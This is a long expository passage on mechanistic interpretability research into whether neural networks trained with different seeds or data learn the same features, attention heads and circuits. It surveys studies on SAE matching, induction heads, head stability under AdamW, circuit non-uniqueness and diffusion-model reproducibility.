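Two features can match closely in direction without affecting a network's output in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched features from different SAEs have similar effects on the output of an image network. In one layer of the network DINOv2, 304 of 2,560 matched pairs (12%) passed. In a later layer, with a dictionary half the size, 1,790 (70%) passed. Almost no pairs passed in the control comparisons. Each comparison used the same trained image network throughout, so a failure can't mean that two training runs of that network learned different features.

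Comparing different networks is harder, because a direction in one has no fixed meaning in another. Peng and colleagues therefore matched features by when they were active across a large set of texts. Between the Google model and one from another developer, about 11,000 of 131,072 features had an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 reached 0.5. The matches included features for trade tariffs, comments in computer code and species of milkvetch, so models with different training histories can share very specific features. The counts don't establish how many features the two models have in common, because instability in the SAEs could account for part of the low share.

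### Features that match after a rotation

Networks with the same architecture but different seeds allow a more controlled comparison. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that separately trained transformers have the same features up to a rotation of the residual stream, the running sum of activations that all the layers share.

McCann tested two kinds of transformer. The first was a two-layer toy with 104,448 weights that reported how deeply sequences of brackets were nested and whether they were valid. The five toys in the main group had identical input and output weights, which stayed fixed while four of them were trained. The second kind was Pythia-70m, a language model with about 71 million weights, and McCann used nine independently trained copies of it. Both kinds are tiny by current standards, and McCann leaves a test on models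 with more than ten billion weights to later work.

McCann trained an SAE on each copy and compared the decoder directions without any rotation. In the later layers of the toy model, at least 98% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was 0.89. By this measure, the copies look almost identical.

The SAE from one copy nevertheless failed to reconstruct the activations of another. McCann measured this by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. In the toy model, the score was negative at every point inside the network. In Pythia-70m, it was negative from the third of the six layers onward.

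The remedy was to find the rotation (possibly combined with a reflection) that best lines up the two sets of activations:

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\ \lVert A_2 O - A_1\rVert_F$$

Matching rows of A₁ and A₂ hold the two copies' activations for the same token, and O can be any matrix that preserves lengths and angles. After this step, the SAE from the first copy reconstructed the second copy's activations with an explained variance of 0.98 to 0.99 in the toy model and 0.85 to 0.99 in Pythia-70m. Five more toy models that shared no weights gave similar results. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations, as one might expect if the random starting weights determine the axes.

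The high decoder similarity is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. In Pythia-70m, features at intermediate layers had an average best-match similarity above 0.9. If two dictionaries of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions differ by a random rotation, that average should be only about 0.16. The SAEs may have started from the same random dictionary and changed little during training, but McCann doesn't report how they were initialized. Until someone resolves this, the 98% figure is poor evidence that the copies share features.

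Successful reconstruction is also weak evidence that training runs share individual features. In the toy experiment, the SAE reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that only aligned the main directions of variation might therefore produce most of the improvement, even if the individual features differed.

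McCann's comparison of when features are active is more informative. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two copies was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. After rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. In the toy model, the averages after rotation ranged from 0.27 to 0.74. The rotation recovers something the copies have in common, but many features still differ in when they are active.

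McCann also claims that the rotation carries steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the activations to change the output, over from one copy to another. The reported experiments only applied these vectors without rotating them, so they don't test this claim. In Pythia-70m, all three vectors disturbed the other copies more than the one they came from, which shows that unrotated vectors don't transfer.

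### Whether a rotated feature is the same feature

It is reasonable to allow for a rotation of the residual stream when matching features, because the rotation doesn't change the computation if the weights rotate to match. Two networks that differ only by such a rotation have the same features in different coordinates.

The claim is testable because a rotation preserves the angles between directions. If the directions for "medical text" and "French" are at right angles in one network and 60° apart in the other, no rotation can line up both. A single rotation that matched thousands of features at once would therefore be strong evidence of a common structure.

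But all the layers share the residual stream, so if the two copies differed only in their coordinates, the same rotation would align them at every layer. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each point in the network. If different layers need different rotations, the layers between them must transform the activations differently in the two copies, so the networks differ by more than their coordinates.

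The image networks that Li and colleagues compared don't have this freedom, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. Two copies that divide the same subspace differently give later layers the same information, but their units detect different things.

It therefore seems reasonable to count two directions as the same feature if one rotation of the entire stream lines them up, they are active on the same inputs, and changing them has the same effect on the output. McCann's results only partly meet the second condition and don't test the third for individual features.

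The toy model also provides some evidence about parts larger than single features. McCann aligned the weights of each copy with those of the first as closely as possible, allowing for rotation and the order of the units, then disabled ten components one at a time. The effects in the first copy correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69. The copies gave almost the same answers but relied on corresponding components to different degrees. This evidence is limited because McCann tested only ten components and the alignment was imperfect, but it suggests that similar features don't guarantee similar circuits.

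An SAE alone can't settle that question, because it describes activations rather than the weights that compute them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide the weights into many simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. In the attention layers of a small language model, these parts typically spanned several heads. Two runs could therefore perform the same operation but distribute it differently among their heads, and comparing individual heads would miss the similarity.

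## Retraining language models and comparing their circuits

Circuits are harder to compare than features because researchers have to find which components work together and then test what each one does. The best-studied circuit in language models is the pair of attention heads described earlier, which continues a phrase that has already appeared in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for it in 34 transformers at many points in training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

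### Induction heads

One test passage was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursleys" appears several times. The tokenizer splits the name into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". The first head records at "leys" that the previous token was "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head uses this record to raise the probability of "leys".

The circuit can also hurt a model's predictions. The passage contains "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter", because it predicted another "Dursley".

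Since the same rule works for any tokens, Olsson and colleagues tested for it with repeated sequences of random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to (drew information from) the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and also raised that token's probability.

In models of every size with more than one layer, such heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same point, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by subtracting the error on the 500th token of a text from the error on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error) and stayed there, regardless of model size.

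One-layer models never formed induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token as well as the current one. With this change, one-layer models also learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

This is good evidence for weak universality, but it doesn't show how closely the circuits match. Induction heads are defined by what they do with repeated text, so two heads can qualify even if the networks around them work differently. In small models without feedforward layers (the layers that process each position separately), removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues didn't run this test on their largest models, and they had only 15 snapshots of each from training.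 They also compared models of different sizes rather than models that differed only in their random seeds.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and colleagues studied other circuits in the Pythia models, including one that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. They followed the circuits across 300 billion tokens of training in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The components that carried out the task changed during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. A researcher who had recorded only which heads were involved would have concluded that the circuit had changed.

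In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Sean Trott compared Pythia models of four sizes trained with different random seeds. He studied "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, as the first head in the induction circuit does. These heads developed along similar paths across seeds and tended to form earlier in the larger models, but their positions in the network were less consistent.

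### Matching attention heads across seeds

These studies each looked for one kind of head or circuit. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead compared all the attention heads in separately trained models. They trained 26 configurations, for a total of 1,210 runs. They trained 24 of these 50 times each. These were small transformers with two, four or eight layers and eight or 16 heads per layer, with or without feedforward layers, trained with either Adam or AdamW. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads), one trained with each optimizer, which they trained five times each.

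Their measure uses a head's attention pattern, a table that shows how each token in a text divides its attention between itself and earlier tokens. For each head in one run, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. The stability of head i is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_i(p),\,A^{n}_j(p)\big)$$

where A(p) is a head's attention pattern on the text p, N is the number of runs, n stands for each of the other runs, and j stands for each head in the same layer of run n. The cosine is 1 if two patterns are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the main tests, P was a set of 100 short texts. Because the measure looks for the best match, the order of the heads within a layer makes no difference.

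In a model with eight layers of eight heads, trained with Adam, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The deeper models generally had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually near the middle. When Bali and colleagues allowed heads to match across layers, the stability scores rose only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, though heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

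A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing how high unrelated heads would score. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token in the text. In a three-token text, both heads attend to the first token from the first position, where it is the only token available, and from the second position, where it is also the previous token. They differ only at the third position, so the cosine similarity of their attention patterns is 0.67. With five tokens it would be 0.4, and with 50 tokens 0.04.

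Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the texts from five to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may also occur because short texts force different heads to look similar.

A layer can also get a high score because its heads resemble each other. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, almost any head in the corresponding layer of another run will be a good match. Bali and colleagues found that heads were most alike within the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle, and stability followed the same pattern. The score doesn't correct for this similarity, so some of the stability of the early and late layers may be due to redundancy. But redundancy would not explain why many distinctive heads in the middle layers lack a close counterpart in other runs.

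Heads without a close counterpart can still be important. Bali and colleagues removed one head at a time and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. In later layers, removing a less stable head tended to raise perplexity more than removing other heads in the same layer. This trend is tentative because the correlations were small and noisy, with only 8 to 16 heads per layer. If it holds, the most important heads in one model's later layers may be the least likely to recur in another model.

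The residual stream, to which all the heads add their outputs, was more stable than the heads. Separate runs might therefore make similar information available to later layers even if different heads supply it. However, Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA, the similarity score for whole representations, and the heads with cosines of attention patterns. The two measures have different scales, and CKA can also be high by chance when the layers are wide and there are few inputs, so the size of the difference in stability is uncertain.

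The study also didn't compare complete circuits. An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not what information it takes or how later layers use it. Two heads with the same pattern could therefore do different jobs.

### What AdamW changes

Bali and colleagues also compared the two optimizers. Both use Adam's step u, and their updates can be written as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(u_t+\lambda\theta_t)$$

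where λ is zero for plain Adam and positive for AdamW. The additional term is weight decay. For example, if η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that no longer affects the error would shrink to about 0.18 over 10,000 steps.

AdamW made the heads clearly more stable between runs in the eight- and 12-layer models with feedforward layers, and in all the models without them. It made little difference in the shallower models with feedforward layers. It hardly changed how well the models predicted new text, as measured by perplexity.

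Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, and each value came from no more than 12 layers. AdamW also reduced the size of the heads' outputs, as expected. This fits the idea that uncontrolled growth makes heads less stable but doesn't prove it, because AdamW's weight decay affects training in other ways too.

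In the linear networks discussed earlier, weight decay made runs agree by balancing the weights of neighbouring layers, but that alone can't explain this result. A head's attention pattern depends on the product of its query and key matrices, so rebalancing the two without changing their product would leave the pattern the same. AdamW must have changed which patterns the heads learned.

Runs trained with AdamW had more similar heads than runs trained with Adam, even though the architecture and data were the same. This is a problem for the argument that networks must share circuits because one algorithm trained them all, where Adam and AdamW count as versions of the same algorithm. So we can't tell how similar two networks' heads will be just from knowing that both were trained with "SGD" in the loose sense.

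The result is also the opposite of what we'd expect if a simpler training rule made networks more alike. Plain Adam has the shorter formula, because it lacks the weight-decay term, but its runs were less similar. A more plausible argument is that the simplicity of the trained network matters, and that AdamW encourages this by keeping the weights small, but that argument relies on a particular pressure in training rather than on the simplicity of the rule. Bali and colleagues compared only these two optimizers and did not vary most other training settings, so it is unclear how widely the result applies.

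### Several valid circuits in one network

Researchers need to know how many valid circuits each network contains before they can say that two networks have different circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

They tested every possible circuit in this network by removing everything else and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers. Eighty-five circuits got every answer right. They then tried to describe the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the units' activations. They found 45,543 descriptions that fit, an average of about 536 per circuit.

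Starting from an algorithm didn't lead to a single answer either. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A and not B, or B and not A". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's activations and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms could be mapped perfectly onto the same network, in 159 ways in total.

If a program picks one of the XOR network's 85 circuits at random, two runs have only a 1 in 85 chance of returning the same circuit. A researcher who used it to compare two exact copies of the network would therefore usually get different circuits, and could mistake the copies for different networks.

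When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. They also question whether a unique explanation is always necessary. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network. But the lack of a unique explanation matters when comparing training runs, because researchers need to know whether a difference comes from the networks or from their choice of explanation.

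The same difficulty arises in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying repeated sequences, a task much like the one that defines induction heads. They used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, and drew the tokens from common or rare words. They extracted three circuits per model under each of five conditions, for a total of 75.

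The method, called ACDC, tests the connections in a network one at a time. It replaces the signal through a connection with the signal from a text without the repetition, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. When a network has backup connections, the result can depend on incidental details. If either of two connections is enough for the task, ACDC can discard the first because the second still works, but it then has to keep the second. With slightly different examples, it might keep the first instead.

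Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number in either. When they repeated an extraction on the same model with new examples of the same kind, the average overlap was 0.795 in the smallest model and only 0.385 in the largest. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.385 share about 56% of their connections. The overlap between circuits for different word frequencies was lower by 0.013 to 0.032, which might suggest that the models copied rare and common words in different ways.

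Further tests gave no reliable evidence of this. Connections found only in the circuits for one frequency improved copying almost as much for the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activations between frequencies also did not disrupt the task. The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were among the most consistent, while many of the others came from heads that spread their attention widely or directed it to the start of the text.

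These tests could detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they first removed components to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts. The circuits they then extracted for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

Some tests of a circuit keep every connection that leaves a selected component, even if the method used to find the circuit discarded most of them. In the Pythia models, this made circuits appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate than when only the selected connections were kept. Two circuits could therefore both pass such a test because of connections that are in neither circuit.

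Comparing circuits across seeds therefore requires a baseline from repeated extractions on one network. An overlap of 0.38 between circuits from two separately trained networks would not be evidence of a difference if two extractions from the same network also overlapped by 0.38. Researchers could also check whether the circuits perform the same function, but this is harder across separately trained networks because a connection in one has no fixed counterpart in the other.

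### Counting the heads that carry an answer

Testing every small set of components avoids depending on a particular search. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for recurrent networks and versions of GPT-2 in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. (This is a different team from the one that studied competing frequencies in modular addition.) They asked how many components they had to swap to make a network give another input's answer.

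They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to output whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even. To test a set of units, they ran a network on two different sequence beginnings and copied the activations of those units from the second run into the first. The network then processed the rest of the sequence. They counted the test as a success if the output was correct for the second beginning.

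For example, if the first beginning is 100, the second is 110 and the ending is 001, the first beginning leads to an even total and the second to an odd one. If the swapped units carry the running total, the network should answer "odd" after the swap, although most of its activations may still come from the first beginning. The team calculated the success rate over all 512 combinations of beginnings and endings. In half of these, both beginnings lead to the same answer, so the success rate would be about 50% even if no units were swapped.

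All 30 networks performed the task with 100% accuracy. Ten networks needed a swap of two units to reach a success rate above 90%, 19 needed three and one needed four. Equally accurate networks therefore differed in how many units carried the total. They might still have used the same general algorithm, because one network can store in three units what another stores in two.

For GPT-2, He and colleagues tested whether models could name the indirect object. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes the correct answer "John". The team ran a model on both versions and copied the outputs of selected attention heads at the last word from one run into the other. The swap succeeded if the model switched to the other version's answer.

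They tested the five copies of GPT-2 small that Stanford researchers had trained with different seeds. In each copy, they chose the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 pairs of sentences. They also tested each of the model's 144 heads alone and every pair of heads. The layers in the table are numbered from 0.

| Seed | Success with best pair | Success with best three | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Layers of best pair |
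|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8 and 10 |
| 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8 and 10 |
| 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8 and 10 |
| 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8 and 10 |
| 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8 and 9 |

All five copies needed two heads at a threshold of 90%, but two of them needed three at 95%. Counting heads can therefore make a gradual difference look like a difference in kind. A threshold of 91% would also have separated those two copies from the rest, although their best pairs of heads worked more than 90% of the time.

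He and colleagues emphasise that equally accurate networks have different circuits, but these five copies also have similarities. In each copy, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold. In four of the copies, the pair came from the same two layers. The heads had different numbers within those layers, but the numbering is arbitrary. This suggests that the copies organise the task in similar ways, though the experiment doesn't show that heads in matching layers do the same job.

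The original GPT-2 small from OpenAI needed three heads at the 90% threshold, and its best pair succeeded only 46.6% of the time. These results differ from those of the five copies much more than the copies' results differ from each other. But OpenAI trained its model separately from the Stanford project, so the seed may not be the cause.

The number of heads can also change within a run. In one of the Stanford copies, the number needed for 95% success went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A difference between two seeds at a single point in training could therefore be temporary.

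Sampling error makes such comparisons even harder. With many sets of heads to choose from, the one that does best on a small sample may do so by luck. He and colleagues considered claims that some set passed a threshold when even the best set actually fell half a percentage point short. Testing every set on 100 pairs of sentences wrongly supported such claims 38% of the time, and testing on 2,000 pairs did so 16% of the time.

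They developed a sequential test that continues until the evidence is strong enough and limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. For the three copies whose best pair was well above 90%, it typically needed 391 to 656 swaps to confirm that two heads were enough. For the two copies close to the threshold, it needed about 44,000 and 73,000.

He and colleagues also applied this test to three larger question-answering models from the Qwen2.5 family, which named the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion weights each needed three heads, while the one with 1.5 billion needed two, so the number of heads didn't consistently rise or fall with size. With only one model of each size, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the variation caused by retraining.

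## Changing the training data and keeping the algorithm

If shared data make networks alike, changing the data should make them differ, even when the training algorithm stays the same. Most studies of retrained networks can't test this, because every run used the same data. For example, Bali and colleagues kept the data fixed and still found attention heads with no close match in other runs. This shows that shared data don't guarantee shared heads, but the heads might have differed even more if each run had used different text.

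### The comparison needed

A proper test needs three kinds of pairs, all with the same architecture and optimizer.

| Data | Seed | What could make the two networks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same | New | Starting weights and order of the examples |
| New | Same | The data |
| New | New | Both |

Suppose a researcher scores how much two networks differ, with 0 meaning they are identical. If pairs that differ only in random seed score 0.30, pairs that differ only in training data score 0.05, and pairs that differ in both score 0.31, then changing the data adds almost nothing to the effect of chance. If the first two scores are swapped, the data account for most of the difference.

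Training on a fresh sample from the same source, such as another 100,000 photographs of faces, tests whether the networks depend on particular examples. Training on data from a different source, such as X-rays, tests whether they depend on the regularities in the data. The claim that shared data make networks alike is mainly about regularities, so if it is true, networks trained on separate samples from the same source should still be alike.

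This design can't rule out a contribution from SGD, since SGD trained every network in it. To measure that contribution, researchers would also have to change the optimizer.

Among language models, the closest match to this design is a 2026 conference abstract by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights and variants that differed only in their starting weights, data order or data subset. The variants gave different output probabilities but became more similar as training went on. The abstract has no figures and doesn't rank the three changes, so it doesn't establish whether the data matter more than the seed. Although the title refers to mechanisms, the abstract describes a comparison of outputs.

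### Separate samples from one source

Diffusion models, a type of image generator, provide more detailed evidence. These networks learn to remove noise from images, and they generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. If two models start from the same noise and produce the same picture, they have probably learned nearly the same function.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes models trained on separate sets of photographs, with near-duplicates removed. With 100,000 photographs of celebrities in each set, two models that started from the same noise generated nearly identical faces, though some starting points led to different faces.

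Models trained on too few photographs memorise them. According to *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023), a model that memorises learns the distribution of its own training images, while one that generalises learns the distribution those images came from. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that memorise separate sets to generate the same images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two models, each trained on 2,048 faces, that generated almost the same images at first but diverged once they began to memorise.

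The training rule stayed the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the models diverged. They diverged when they went from learning what the two training sets had in common to learning what was peculiar to each.

A simple case shows how separate samples can lead to the same function. Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the noise has variance s². The best estimate of the original number from a noisy value y is

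$$\hat{x} = m + \frac{v}{v+s^2}\,(y-m)$$

If m = 0, v = 4 and s² = 1, the best estimate is 0.8y. Another large sample might share no numbers with the first and have a variance of 4.04 instead of 4, which would change the factor only from 0.800 to 0.802.

For images, the corresponding statistics are the pixel averages and correlations that networks tend to learn first. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) cites two studies that found these shared statistics to be an important factor in the agreement. It also cites work that found the agreement between models with different architectures.

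*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) replicated the main result with two sets of 100,000 faces, but found that the two models diverged when tested on images with only a little noise. The models seem to have learned the same broad structure of faces but different fine detail, which a few simple statistics of the data wouldn't determine.

### The same text with new seeds

PolyPythias is a set of 50 language models trained on the same collection of English documents, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues found that accuracy was usually consistent across seeds, as were the times at which the models learned linguistic information. But models with the same accuracy often gave different answers.

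They measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on 25% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Kappa was higher early in training, about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. The researchers suspect this was because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers.

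Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, had sudden jumps in training error and unusually low final accuracy. A researcher with only one run at that size could have mistaken such a result for a property of the architecture or the data. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were combined into batches, so the study can't separate these two sources of chance.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to track how far apart the models' predictions were, for five of the ten seeds at each size. It found four phases. For about the first 16 steps, the models treated all words as almost equally likely. By step 256 they had learned how common each word is, and their predictions became very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000, as the models began to use context,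 their predictions moved sharply apart. After that, the predictions slowly came together again.

The models' predictions of the text improved throughout, even while they were becoming less like each other. This is possible because models can improve in different directions. Suppose the true probabilities of three words are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Two models that give each word a probability of one third diverge from the truth by 0.148 and from each other by 0. If one then learns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other learns 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, each diverges from the truth by 0.058, but they now diverge from each other by 0.22.

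In the last phase, the predictions of the largest models converged fastest, while those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, their predictions ended further apart than they had been before training. This fits the idea that data make networks alike, because the data contain many examples of common words and few of rare ones. The last phase began at about the time induction heads form, but Fehlauer and colleagues didn't test whether these heads cause the predictions to converge.

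Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, varied the architecture as well. They trained a transformer, a modern recurrent network (RWKV) and a state-space model (Mamba). The last two have no attention heads. They trained each architecture with six seeds, and for each seed all three received the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, both across seeds and across architectures.

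All the models also went through similar phases. Early in training, their predictions followed the frequency of single words. Later they followed the frequency of pairs of words, then of longer sequences, and moved away from the simpler statistics. Existing models with up to 12 billion weights, trained on another collection of text, went through the phases in the same order. Word frequency, the frequency of short sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

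The similarity across architectures suggests that the text, or the task of predicting it, is a cause. But the test is weaker than it may look, because both collections are mostly ordinary English and so share many regularities. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that correlation can hide differences. Two models that predict words based only on how common each word is would have a correlation close to 1 even if one were far more confident than the other. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 of the models themselves, on only about 2.1 billion tokens each. Induction heads usually begin to form at slightly more than that, so circuits that use earlier text may have barely developed in these models.

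The agreement is also limited to predictions. Mamba and RWKV have no attention heads, so they must use different components from a transformer to copy from earlier text.

The set-up also affects how much the seed changes the course of training. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 copies of each of several networks and used statistics of the weights to summarise each run as a path through a few stages. In modular addition, the runs took different paths, and some learned the general solution thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. In image classification, all 40 runs took the same path.

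When Hu and colleagues removed two standard parts of the image network that stabilise training, its runs began to vary as well. When they added similar parts to networks that had shown grokking, the seed mattered much less. The difference was therefore not due to the task. The paths describe the weights only in broad terms, so runs on the same path could still have different circuits.

### Data that permit several rules

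Shared data can make networks agree only as far as the data favour one solution. If two rules give the same answer for every training example, they have the same training error, so something else must determine which rule a network learns.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied this with small transformers trained to turn statements into questions. A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to work out the structure of the sentence and move the main auxiliary. Both rules turn "The dog can chase the cat that can't swim" into "Can the dog chase the cat that can't swim?" They differ for "The dog that can't swim can run". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?", while moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Can the dog that can't swim run?"

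The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and the researchers tested the networks on sentences where only the structural rule works. The networks also had to copy statements, and Qin and colleagues varied the kinds of statements. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog that can't swim can run". Others had extra clauses only at the end.

Qin and colleagues trained networks from 50 random seeds on each kind of data. Every network formed the ambiguous questions perfectly. None of the 50 learned the structural rule when no copied statement had a clause in the middle, but most did when all the copied statements had one. The copied statements never showed how to form a question from such a sentence, yet they changed which rule the networks applied. The researchers suggest that when a clause separates the subject from the verb, tracking the sentence's structure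 is a more efficient way to predict its words.

With a mixture of both kinds, some runs kept switching between rules during training. The runs that settled on one rule got either 0% or 100% of the test sentences right. The mixture changed the odds of each outcome, and the seed determined which one occurred. If 90% of runs learned one rule and 10% the other, two runs picked at random would agree 82% of the time. With an even split, they would agree half the time.

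These results are evidence against even weak universality for this task, since networks with the same architecture, optimizer and data learned different general rules. They also show how strongly the data can matter, because changing the copied statements altered the outcome in nearly every run.

Pretrained models can split in a similar way. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, after further training on the same data. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classifying layer.

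One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often succeed by checking whether the two sentences contain the same words, but this fails for "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". On test sentences like these, some copies relied on shared words and others used sentence structure.

Juneja and colleagues then averaged the weights of pairs of copies in varying proportions. When both copies came from the same group, the averaged models usually worked well on the original task. When they came from different groups, the error rose at intermediate proportions, forming the kind of barrier that researchers look for when they merge networks. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so differences in how their units are numbered are unlikely to explain the barriers. The barriers therefore suggest that the groups differ internally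 as well as in behaviour, though they don't identify the circuits responsible.

The researchers followed the groups during training on a second task, which was to recognise questions with the same meaning. Copies near the boundary sometimes moved towards the larger group, but those well inside a group became more firmly part of it. This is evidence of path dependence, because small early differences affected which strategy a copy ended up with.

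### Repetition and the choice of mechanism

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, built a language in which two rules agree on every training document. A document might give Ann's city as Rome three times and later as Oslo once, along with facts about other people. Asked for Ann's city, the network should answer "Oslo". It could choose the most recent value or the rarest one, and in this language they are always the same:

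$$\text{most recent value} = \text{least frequent value}$$

To separate the rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents. In the example, they would keep the first "Rome" and change the other two to "Oslo", so that Oslo is still the most recent value but Rome is now the rarest. They checked whether the edit raised the probability of "Rome" relative to "Oslo". If it did so in nearly every document, the network favoured rare values. If it lowered the relative probability in nearly every document, the network favoured repeated values. An increase in about half the documents would mean that repetition had no consistent effect.

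They combined five levels of repetition with five distances between the last update and the question, and trained networks from three seeds in each of the 25 settings. All 75 networks were at least 99.9% accurate on ordinary documents.

| Copies of the old value | Average share of documents where the edit favoured the old value | Step at which retrieval formed, on average (two of the seeds) |
|---|---|---|
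| 3 | 0.479 | 5,500 and 6,100 |
| 5 | 0.768 | 1,740 and 2,660 |
| 8 | 0.858 | 740 and 1,180 |
| 12 | 0.962 | 400 and 420 |
| 16 | 0.879 | 400 and 400 |

On average, more repetition made the networks favour rare values more consistently, except at the highest level. But results varied widely between seeds. In eight of the 25 settings, the shares for the three seeds fell on both sides of one half. In the most extreme case they were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, so a researcher with only one of these runs could have confidently drawn either conclusion, depending on the run.

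The timing was much more consistent. Before they learned to find the right fact, many networks copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. This shortcut worked at most a third of the time if three distances were equally common. Networks abandoned it sooner when the old value appeared more often, and the order was similar for every seed.

Liao and Liang conclude that the data determine when a mechanism appears but not which one appears. This holds for single settings, but their averages suggest that repetition affected how likely each mechanism was to appear, much as the mixture of sentences did in Qin and colleagues' work.

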